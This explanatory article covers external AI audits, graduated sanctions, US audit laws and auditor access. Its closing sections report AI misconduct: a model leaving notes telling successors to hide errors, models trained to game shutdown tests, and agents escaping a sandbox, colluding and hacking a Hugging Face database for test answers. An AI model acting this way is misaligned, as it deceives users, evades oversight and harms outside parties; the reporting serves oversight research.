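# External independent audits of AI systems and graduated sanctions, from warnings to restricted operation

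## What external audits and graduated sanctions are

An external audit of an AI system is a structured check in which an outside party assesses the system and the company behind it against criteria stated in advance, then signs the conclusions. Graduated sanctions are responses to a bad result, ordered by severity: a warning, then an order to fix the fault by a certain date, then a fine, and near the top a restriction on what the system may do. The audited company is called the auditee, and the ordered set of sanctions is called a sanction ladder.

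Audits and graduated sanctions were paired before they were applied to AI. Research on communities that share a natural resource, much of it by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, identified features that long-lasting arrangements tend to have. *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions*, a table of those features, lists two of them next to each other: monitors who audit how people use the resource, and penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence.

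### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

*Conformity assessment* (2020), a shared vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines an audit as a process of gathering information about something and judging objectively how far it meets specified requirements. The requirements have to exist before the audit starts, since otherwise the auditor wouldn't know what information to gather. *Audit*, from the European Union Agency for Railways, reproduces another ISO definition, under which the process must also be documented and the auditors must not be responsible for what they check. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) lists standards, statutes and the organisation's own policies among the possible requirements. An organisation's own policies are especially relevant to AI, because developers write many of the rules they are audited against.

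A model evaluation is narrower than an audit. For example, someone might give a model 1,000 questions about making toxins and count how many it answers, but the count doesn't show whether the model is acceptable until someone decides how many answers are too many. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them, and "verification" for confirming that a particular claim is true. They think an audit of a frontier developer (one whose general-purpose systems are within about a year of the best) needs both, plus secure access to non-public information. An auditor may therefore run evaluations or read the developer's own, but will also go through internal records and interview staff. People use the terms more loosely in public debate. A Jefferson Public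 Radio report from October 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, describes AI evaluators as the people who audit AI systems.

Certification is a statement by an independent party that someone has shown the requirements to be met. An audit can be done well and find that requirements are not met, but a certificate is issued only after a good result. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, "suspension" is a temporary restriction of the certificate. This matters for sanctions because a company can keep selling the product while its certificate is suspended, unless a law or a contract makes the certificate a condition of sale.

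Government inspections differ from private audits mainly in the authority behind them. An inspector acts for a body that can usually compel entry and impose penalties, while a private auditor reports findings and leaves penalties to others. Inspections also tend to start differently. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, compared audit systems across several industries and found that public inspectors seem to respond to complaints or signs of risk more often than they visit everyone, because they are short of staff.

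### First, second and third parties

Auditors sort audits by who performs them. In a first-party audit, a company checks itself. According to ISO/IEC, the audit is still first-party if the company brings in a consultant whom it controls. A second-party auditor has an interest in using the product, as when a bank examines a software supplier before signing a contract. A third-party auditor is independent of the supplier and has no such interest.

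Sources differ on whether regulators are second or third parties. ISO/IEC give regulators that protect consumers as an example of a second party, while the definition on the railway agency's page counts government agencies as third parties, and the 2026 ISO guidelines also class statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. This difference seems to matter little, and who pays the auditor matters much more. Raji and colleagues point out that people may call a hired consultant a "third party" even though the auditee pays the consultant, and they reserve "external" oversight for outsiders with no contract or employment tie to the company. By that stricter test, many AI audits would not be external, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. In ordinary use, though, an external audit is one by any outside party that signs its own conclusions, and whether the payment compromises it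 has to be argued case by case.

Journalists and academics who investigate AI products without the company's cooperation have exposed some of the worst failures, but Raji and colleagues note that this work is not conventionally considered auditing.

### Once round the cycle

In a hypothetical example, a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to read invoices, match them to orders and send payments. The agent must take no more than 1 unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks, and an outside auditor checks it once a year.

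1. Somebody sets a criterion. A regulator, or perhaps the company's bank, defines an unauthorised action (paying a supplier whom no one has approved, or exceeding a spending limit) and fixes the figure of 1 per 1,000. That figure is the operating threshold, the level of measured safety below which the agent may no longer run without restrictions.
2. An outsider measures. The auditor takes 10,000 tasks from the agent's logs and finds 30 unauthorised actions.
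3. Somebody compares the result with the threshold. Thirty in 10,000 is 3 per 1,000, three times the limit.
4. A response follows. The regulator orders a corrective action, meaning a specified repair by a specified date. Until then the agent goes into restricted operation: it may prepare payments, but an employee has to approve each one before any money moves.
5. The auditor checks again before anyone lifts the restriction. In 10,000 new tasks the repaired agent attempts 4 unauthorised actions, or 0.4 per 1,000. The return condition, in this case a result within the threshold, holds. The agent goes back to sending payments by itself until the next annual audit.

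The auditor can still measure the agent's performance under the restriction in step 4, because the agent keeps proposing payments and a bad proposal counts against it even though an employee stops it. If the regulator had switched the agent off completely, step 5 would have needed a test environment, and people would then argue about whether the agent behaves the same way there. The sanction depends on the audit result, so a narrow first miss might lead only to a warning, while failing three years in a row could lead to a fine as well as the restriction.

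An agent can pass this audit and still be unsafe. This is a compliance audit, which checks whether the agent kept to the rule. An adequacy assessment would judge whether 1 in 1,000 is a sensible limit. If the agent handles a million payments a year, the rule allows 1,000 unauthorised actions. Auditing once a year is also a weakness, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They would add reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

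Some designs for AI already include parts of this cycle. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the last two steps for contributions to AI research. If a contribution fails its audit, the organisation must pause the release of every system that depends on it, including internal releases. If the auditors could not assess the contribution, the same pause applies until the audit meeting takes place. An appeal does not by itself suspend the pause, which ends once the repair has passed verification. The scheme is strict and makes clear how releases can resume, but its sanction is a single large step, so it is hardly graduated.

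*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes software with something closer to graduated responses. A program computes a metric, such as a measure of fairness or privacy, and compares it with a stored threshold. If the metric fails, the program records the failure, sends an alert, or halts the process, depending on its setting. The paper reports trials on two systems that the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk. The tool shows that steps 3 and 4 are easy enough to automate once the metric and the threshold exist, but it is a compliance tool, and its alerts are not legal sanctions.

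### "Safe mode" and the law

People often call restricted operation "safe mode", a computing phrase with no settled legal meaning. It could mean that an agent loses some permissions, a model answers fewer kinds of question, or only certain customers may use the system. In each case, the system keeps running under restrictions until somebody shows that stated conditions hold.

No AI law in force in December 2026 appears to impose such a restriction automatically when a measured score falls below a threshold. Illinois requires audits of the largest developers, but under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", which is a judgement rather than a score. The state enforces the Act through civil penalties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level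 Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The nearest example is China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the Standardization Administration of China that took effect on 1 November 2025. It sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and supports their filing and registration with the authorities. According to the compliance site Tech Jack Solutions, a service must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions and refuse at least 95% of 300 questions that it ought to refuse. The standard is formally a recommendation, but the same site notes that it becomes an obligation in practice when regulators refer to it in their own measures. These thresholds have real consequences, but they apply at filing. For the payments agent, the equivalent would be a test before it is put into use, rather than a yearly check that can take away its permission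 to send money.

### How the idea reached AI

*Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) is an early and fairly complete proposal by twenty authors from universities, government and industry. They wanted independent audits for "highly automated systems", meaning systems that analyse data, make a decision and then act on it, such as self-driving cars and some medical and trading systems. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft and several Tesla cars were still recent. They thought the many lists of ethical principles for AI then in circulation were worthy but of no practical help to anyone designing or running a system.

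They proposed a risk assessment before a system goes into use, an audit trail while it runs, and adherence to the rules of each place and industry in which it operates, rather than more principles. The audit trail, the most concrete part, is modeled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. The system logs what it did and in what circumstances so that investigators can reconstruct a failure or near miss, and the owners publish the data in anonymous form. The broader approach was modeled on financial auditing. Experts and the public would turn existing laws and good practice into audit rules with two possible outcomes, compliant or non-compliant.

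Rules like that produce clear findings, but they don't separate small failures from serious ones, as graduated sanctions require. Falco and colleagues left the consequences to insurers, courts and government agencies. An insurer could refuse to cover a company that kept no logs. A court could hold a carmaker liable for leaving out a safeguard that careful firms provide, such as a driver ready to take over. Agencies already had the power to fine companies or shut them down. Falco and colleagues put these sanctions in no particular order, and they preferred incentives, such as tax benefits, while regulators were still learning about the risks. They also mentioned a more aggressive option, probably the closest they came to an automatic restriction, in which local networks would enforce a jurisdiction's rules on any automated system connected to them.

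In 2022, Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in finance, environmental protection, telecommunications, transport and health care. They found that the schemes differed widely in who chose the auditor, who paid, and what had to happen after the audit. All of them gave auditors some access to confidential information, which outsiders examining AI mostly lacked. The researchers doubted that audits alone would make companies accountable, and they gave examples of companies using results for their own purposes. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, advertised perfect accuracy under a civil liberties group's test method while it faced legal action over how it had obtained its photographs of faces.

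From 2023, outside testing of the most capable models grew on a voluntary basis. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems which the developers then fixed. The developers kept considerable influence over when the testing happened, what it covered and what anyone could publish.

On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first US state law to require frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). New York City had earlier mandated bias audits of hiring software. The Illinois requirement begins in 2028. In the meantime, AI agents undergoing tests of their hacking ability had attacked real business and government websites, and Jefferson Public Radio reports that the heads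 of leading AI companies afterwards committed to outside audits. In September, California enacted standards for independent verification organizations, which would employ AI evaluators, and created a public registry of evaluators. Its governor also asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should set standards for what counts as an adequate audit.

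## How a periodic audit is run, from scope to published report

An Illinois law and a US House bill set out how an outside audit of a frontier developer should run. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires a yearly compliance audit from 2028. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) repeats much of the Illinois wording and adds adequacy assessments, at least every six months, for the very largest developers.

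Suppose a developer promises in its frontier AI framework (its published document on how it limits catastrophic risks) to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that gives useful help in more than 5% of attempts. A compliance auditor checks that the developer tested every model and held back the ones that failed. An adequacy assessor asks whether 5% is tolerable, and whether the test is thorough enough to show what a determined user could get out of the model. The result of a compliance audit therefore doesn't show whether the framework itself is good.

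### Which developers the duties cover

The Illinois Act requires audits only of "large frontier developers". A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The audit duty and the duty to have a framework both begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first meets the definition, whichever is later. Because the two duties begin together and the Act sets no deadline for the first audit report, the first reports may not appear until well into 2028.

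The federal bill uses the same computing figure but counts spending as well as revenue, both over the previous 36 months. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A young laboratory that earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on its models would need a yearly compliance audit under the bill but not under the Illinois Act.

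Both texts cover only catastrophic risk. Broadly, this means a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The invoice-paying agent in the earlier example would almost certainly fall outside both texts. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors examine much more, including ordinary malfunctions, data theft, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

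The FRONTIER Act is a bill whose text is still changing. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Trahan has since been rewriting it. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but the full text was not public ten days later. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) add in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also have auditors examine recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI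 to develop its own successors while people do little of the work. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

Until one of these duties takes effect, outside audits of American frontier developers depend largely on voluntary promises. The most prominent are in the White House Accord of September 2026, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Trump. According to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the accord consists mostly of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Internal auditors know the company and can check it every day, but they work for the people under review, so external auditors have more freedom to report unwelcome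 findings, even though they visit less often. The accord left open the possibility of regulation, though Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself.

### Scope and criteria

An audit starts with a contract that fixes its scope. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways in which a poorly chosen scope can let a correct finding about one part of a company mislead people about the whole. The audit may cover only a well-controlled public chatbot when the developer also runs an internal research model with far broader permissions. The configuration the auditor examined may no longer be the one in use, because someone later relaxed a filter or gave the model a new tool. Components that are safe separately may form an unsafe system when combined. A company may also protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) exposed on an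 internal server, where someone could steal them and run the model without any safeguards.

For these reasons they want auditors to assess the company as a whole. The Illinois Act partly does this by requiring a developer's framework to cover internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight.

The criteria come next. In Illinois the auditor checks the company against the Act's whole section on frameworks. That section requires the company to publish a framework on ten listed topics and review it every year, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. It also requires the company to comply with its framework, so the auditor checks that too. The federal compliance audit is narrower, since the auditor compares the company only with its own framework. Under the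 bill's July wording, a late report on a new model would be a violation, but it is not clear that the auditor would have to look for it.

An adequacy assessment needs a criterion from outside the company. The US House of Representatives bill sets one, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations (IVOs) to make the assessment. An IVO would judge the framework, the company's governance, and how the company monitors risks and responds to those it finds.

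### Planning and gathering evidence

Before testing anything, the auditor should write down the questions, the measurements and what would count as success. Scientists call this pre-registration, and it stops an auditor from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the results. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own methods, rather than confirm that the company's methods gave the company's answer, and to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected. That freedom conflicts slightly with pre-registration, so an auditor who changes the plan midway should at least record the change and the reason.

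Suppose a company says that it tests every model before release. The auditor might get a list of all releases, pick some of them, and ask for the dated test records. The auditor would then repeat a few of the tests to see whether the scores hold up, and interview whoever approved each release about how the decision was really made. The auditor should also check that the model in the test records is the one customers are using. Brundage and colleagues suggest doing this with statistical "signatures" that compare the behaviour of the two models. The company should promise not to keep the auditor's test questions or train on them, and the auditor can plant marked items among the questions to find out later whether the company broke that promise.

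Both American texts give the auditor access to whatever is reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but let the developer restrict how the auditor works. In Illinois, the developer may require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and may limit note-taking and copying. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Under the federal bill's milder rule for adequacy assessments, the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

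### Draft findings and the right to correct them

Auditors make mistakes, particularly when they have known a company's records for only a few weeks. Suppose a draft states that the company released a model on 3 May without testing it. The company then produces a test record from 1 May, which staff had filed under the model's internal code name. The auditor should correct the draft. If the company instead replies that the missing test was unimportant, it is disputing a judgement, and the auditor should keep the finding and record the objection. Brundage and colleagues recommend set points at which a company may respond, a written record of its responses and the auditor's answers, and arbitration for prolonged disputes.

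The audit provisions of the Illinois Act contain no rule about drafts, so each contract will have to specify how they are handled. The July version of the federal bill requires the IVO to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. This prevents the developer from withholding the final report or negotiating over it before the government receives it, although nothing in the bill appears to stop an IVO from checking facts beforehand.

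A draft stage also affects what the public learns, because the company may repair a fault before the final version. This is good for safety, but the published report may then describe the company as being in better order than the auditor found it. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies can make repairs before publication, and partly for that reason most of their sample conclusions are favourable. Publishing the original finding with the date of the repair would be more informative.

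### The signed report

Under the Illinois General Assembly's Act, the report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied". It must describe any material deviation, explain it, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe their methods and the kind of information they reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report to certify the results. According to Brundage and colleagues, requiring lead auditors to sign their findings has improved results in financial auditing.

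The responsible officer signing a federal adequacy assessment would certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts, and that the work followed the regulations.

### Redaction, publication and follow-up

An Illinois developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy on its website, along with a high-level summary of the findings. It may redact what it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it has a frontier model in use, plus five years.

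The developer makes the redactions, and the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy. The same redactions apply if they ask for access to the report. This looks like a weakness, because the officials who enforce the Act may not see the passage that would give them reason to act. For adequacy assessments, the federal bill instead sends the IVO's report directly to the Commerce Department, which can obtain the unredacted version and the supporting material on request. An official who thinks a company has removed too much from the public version can ask for a review, which the department must finish within 30 days.

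Readers will mostly see the summary, which the company supplies under the Illinois Act. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor attest that the summary is fair. The Act doesn't require this, but it does forbid materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework.

The two texts differ most in what happens next. The Illinois auditor makes recommendations, but the audit provisions set no deadline for the company to respond, so an unrepaired fault may turn up again in the following year's audit. The US House of Representatives bill sets deadlines. If a very large developer receives an adequacy assessment on 1 June, it must tell the IVO by 15 June what it has done or will do about each recommended corrective action. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 June at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. By 1 July the developer must send the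 government a report that includes the opinion. Missing these deadlines can lead to fines.

### How much confidence a finding deserves

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The levels distinguish between audits that may reach the same conclusion on different evidence, such as a finding of no serious problems after three weeks of sending questions to a model or after a year inside the company. A high level does not imply a favourable conclusion, since an auditor could report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

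| Level | Duration and rough cost | What the auditor can conclude | What could still be wrong | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system shows no glaring problem under standard tests | Practice may differ from the documents; the company may have other systems | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | In the areas sampled, the company does what its policies promise | Faults outside the sample; deliberate fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
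| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The company has no large training run that it has not disclosed | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The finding holds even if the company is trying hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

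At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company says on trust. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no evidence, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A bank or a regulator learns something from this about that system for a short time, and very little about the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that some other fields wouldn't count such work as an audit. They place a review by the evaluation organisation METR at this level. In that review, METR examined Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

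At AAL-2 the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor might report that it repeated the company's tests, got the same results, and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. An audit at this level can expose carelessness, or a company that publishes only its flattering scores. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't lying and that the samples are representative. At AAL-3 the auditor stays for years and may examine anything. AAL-4 draws on arms control and is meant to produce findings that two rival governments could both accept.

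AAL-1 is the recommended minimum for frontier AI in general, and AAL-2 is the recommended near-term goal for the leading companies. These could, for example, be companies that in the past year produced a system within three months of the best then available. The dates in the table are forecasts that depended on investment, not a schedule. AAL-2 needed agreed ways of protecting developers' secrets and more standard methods, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 needed a good deal of research.

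The Illinois Act sets no assurance level. The detailed assessment of internal controls suggests AAL-2, but the audit provisions don't expressly require model testing, and an auditor could probably satisfy them by reading documents and interviewing staff. Anyone who relies on an Illinois report will need to judge the level themselves from how the auditor worked and what the auditor saw.

### When to audit, and when a finding expires

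A yearly audit works well for things that change slowly, such as who has authority to stop a release, but poorly for models, because a developer that releases a new one every two months will put out about six between audits. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing each part of a developer's work as often as its speed of change requires. Governance and security would get deep reviews once or twice a year, while the event-triggered reviews and automated monitoring mentioned earlier would cover models and their settings.

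Illinois requires only the yearly audit. The FRONTIER Act would let the IVO decide when adequacy assessments take place, with no more than six months between them. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or a major change to a model, or to check whether a repair had worked. The US House of Representatives bill also requires an IVO to report within seven days if new information or a change in a model leads it to decide that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid. The developer then has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do.

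Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test a model that may pose systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it means a shortage of evaluators weakens the rule. The code also calls only for an evaluation of the model, which is less than an audit of the company.

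Whatever the interval between audits, the auditor should state what each finding depends on and when it expires. Brundage and colleagues call for "live certification", in which a conclusion automatically lapses once a condition it depends on fails. In the payments agent example, the auditor found 0.4 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks on its second visit, against a limit of 1. Suppose the auditor attaches four conditions to that finding: the company keeps the same model, it keeps the same spending limits, suppliers' invoices stay in their present formats, and weekly monitoring shows no more than 1 unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks. The following year might then go like this.

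- **1 March 2027.** The auditor signs the report. The finding expires on 29 February 2028.
- **14 June 2027.** The company moves the agent to a newer model. The finding was about the old one, so it lapses. An employee approves each payment while the auditor comes back.
- **28 June 2027.** In 10,000 tasks the new model attempts 7 unauthorised actions, or 0.7 per 1,000. The auditor issues a finding for the new model but keeps the February expiry date, because this short review didn't re-examine the company's approval rules.
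- **6 September 2027.** Monitoring software counts 12 unauthorised actions in the past week's 6,000 tasks, or 2 per 1,000. The company has changed nothing, but a big supplier has redesigned its invoices and the agent misreads the totals. The auditor suspends the finding.
- **20 September 2027.** The company has repaired the agent, which now attempts 5 unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks. The auditor restores the finding and adds the new invoice format to the conditions.
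- **10 January 2028.** The next full audit begins, seven weeks before the old finding runs out.
- **29 February 2028.** The old finding expires, and would have done so even in a year without incidents.

With only a yearly audit, the finding of 1 March would have stood all year. In June it would have been correct only by luck, because the new model turned out to be good enough. In September it would have been wrong, and a release schedule would not have warned anyone, because the change came from outside the company. The fixed expiry date is for gradual changes that meet none of the conditions, such as experienced staff leaving.

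It is hard to decide which changes to a model should cancel an audit's finding. If every adjustment does, the company will put off useful repairs to avoid another review, but if only a completely new model does, the finding will often be out of date. Brundage and colleagues note that AI has no agreed standard for this, whereas financial auditors have thresholds for what is material. The federal bill would have the Commerce Department define a "substantial modification" by regulation. In Illinois, each developer's framework describes how the developer itself decides when a modified model needs a new public report.

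### Do compliance audits reward vague promises?

A compliance audit can produce worse findings for a company that makes more demanding commitments. For example, one developer might commit to running 40 named tests on every model and delaying the release if the model fails any of them, while another commits only to "appropriate measures". If the first company skips a single test, its auditor may have to report a deviation, but the second company is difficult to fault whatever it does. A customer who compares the two reports will think the second company is safer, and the first company's lawyers will probably suggest softer wording at the framework's next yearly review.

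The Illinois Act limits this in two ways. A framework must cover all ten topics, including the thresholds a developer uses to decide that a model may be dangerous, so a promise of "appropriate measures" isn't enough. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which lets critics see if it has weakened a promise. But the Act lets the developer decide where to set the thresholds. Even the auditor's recommendations are supposed to be about complying with the Act, and a weak threshold is easy to comply with. The federal bill could be stricter because the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, but how much stricter depends on regulations that have not been written.

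Auditors and companies may also learn to tick boxes. Brundage and colleagues warn that once a measurement becomes a target, companies work to score well on it, and that formal standards take years to revise while AI changes within months. They would keep the goals fixed and let the methods change, but they also warn that very flexible rules allow companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the IVO model, argues that the FRONTIER Act takes the right approach because it sets one outcome, adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and writes no test method into law. Competing IVOs would improve their methods, and the government could revoke the licence of one whose work proved unsound.

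This is a reasonable answer to box-ticking, but the test is still vague. To decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, an IVO has to estimate both, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that a sizeable risk is acceptable. It is still an improvement for an outsider to make the judgement, using methods the government has reviewed. Only very large developers would get this second assessment, and the rest would have the compliance audit alone.

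The objection therefore seems largely right about compliance audits on their own. They can still catch a company that doesn't do what it says, but they give it little reason to promise more. Adequacy assessments would help if somebody acts on them. The July text requires a developer to explain in writing how it will respond to the IVO's recommendations, but not to carry them out, though later regulations might. Fathom, which otherwise praises the bill, asks for government powers to make companies close such gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

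## What auditors must be able to see

Nobody can judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate without seeing how they work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that each developer still decided how much access to give outsiders, who often could only send questions to a model and read the answers. By the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had both agreed to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with some or all of the access its employees have. The two companies differ a good deal in what they let the evaluators see and publish.

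### What each kind of access can establish

With black-box access, the auditor sends prompts to the finished model and reads its responses. Brundage and colleagues treat this as the minimum, preferably with control over settings such as how much the model reasons before it answers. Black-box access is a good way to prove that a model can do something, such as write working attack code, because one success is enough. A refusal is much weaker evidence that the model can't, because a different prompt might have worked.

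Black-box tests also do little to explain a result. Suppose the payments agent from the earlier example pays a fictitious supplier in 3 of 1,000 tests. It may have misread the invoices, or its training may have rewarded it for clearing the queue quickly. These faults need different repairs but produce the same score.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect a model's weights, its architecture (the design of the network) and its activations (the numbers it computes while working on a prompt). Gray-box access gives the auditor part of this. An auditor who has the weights can retrain a copy of the model to see whether it still contains dangerous knowledge that its refusals conceal. The activations might show whether the payments agent detected that a supplier was missing from the approved list before paying it. Methods for reading activations are still imperfect, so an auditor would want other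 evidence before signing a serious finding.

Training checkpoints are copies of a model that the developer saves at different points in training. An auditor can use them to work out roughly when a behaviour began, then look up what the training was rewarding at the time. OpenAI has published a case where this would help. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training that advised future versions of itself to hide errors from users. An auditor who saw only the finished model might never find out about this.

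Training data and test logs can also show whether a good score is meaningful. A model might do well on a test of whether it resists shutdown because its developer trained it to do well on that test. John Steidley of Palisade Research, which studies AI risks, says in TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* that an outsider can tell whether this has happened only with the training data and logs, which companies are reluctant to show.

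Other company records show what the developer knew and what it did about it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, lists incident logs, transcripts of agents at work, internal policies, assessments of how well monitoring works, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. But records omit problems that nobody has noticed, and a policy may describe a practice that staff have abandoned.

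Interviews can fill some of these gaps. An engineer may know which check people skip when a deadline is close, or which question the auditor has forgotten to ask. But people misremember, and they may be afraid to criticise their employer, so a finding that rests on interviews alone is fairly weak. In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on non-public evidence. METR has also sent a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that the answers contained information about internal AI use and monitoring that was missing from the companies' public documents.

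Auditors learn the most when they combine these kinds of access. Suppose a developer says its monitoring software reads everything its internal AI agents do. The auditor can't test this claim by prompting the model. The written policy matches the claim, but an engineer mentions in an interview that one group of research machines runs outside the monitor. The auditor then runs a harmless test agent on those machines, has it do something forbidden, and checks whether an alert arrives. This test requires access to the company's working systems, with roughly the permissions of the staff who assess risk there. Charnock and colleagues recommend this level of access, partly because some weaknesses appear only where two systems connect.

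### How the argument has changed since 2024

The case for deeper access goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation that took part in the work, says on its website that a good evaluator should establish how a system behaves and understand why, and that looking inside the model gives more confidence in a claim that it is safe. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) made a similar case and added that auditors may need to understand a model's internals to check whether it complies with regulations.

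Since then, more of the concern has shifted to what happens inside companies before a release. Developers now run large numbers of agents internally, and Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that Anthropic's model Claude was writing over 80% of the company's internal code by June 2026. Such a model could damage the research on its own successors before any customer had used it. An auditor with complete access to the released model's weights would still learn little about this risk, because it depends on which permissions the company gave its internal agents and who was watching them.

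### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Transformer reports that the models were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable, unreleased model. They escaped from the isolated test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and content, including the answers to the test.

METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the HuggingFace hack and published a long report in late August. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main findings in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*. About 1,200 separate agents found a shared message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Nobody had set them up as a team, and each put aside its own task. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week and obtained the files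 they were after.

The report quotes the agents' recorded reasoning, which shows that many joined mainly to help other agents. OpenAI's own technical report, published at about the same time, reconstructed the agents' activity and explained why safeguards had failed, but quoted almost none of the models' reasoning, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have learned much less about why the agents cooperated, which is probably the most important thing to know for preventing a repeat.

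An auditor can have every record and still miss something important in it. In this case, there was far too much material for a small team to read. At 500 messages or files a day, one person would need 140 working days to get through 70,000. The investigators therefore used other AI agents to search for harmful actions. They acknowledged the limitations and biases of this method, as Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*.

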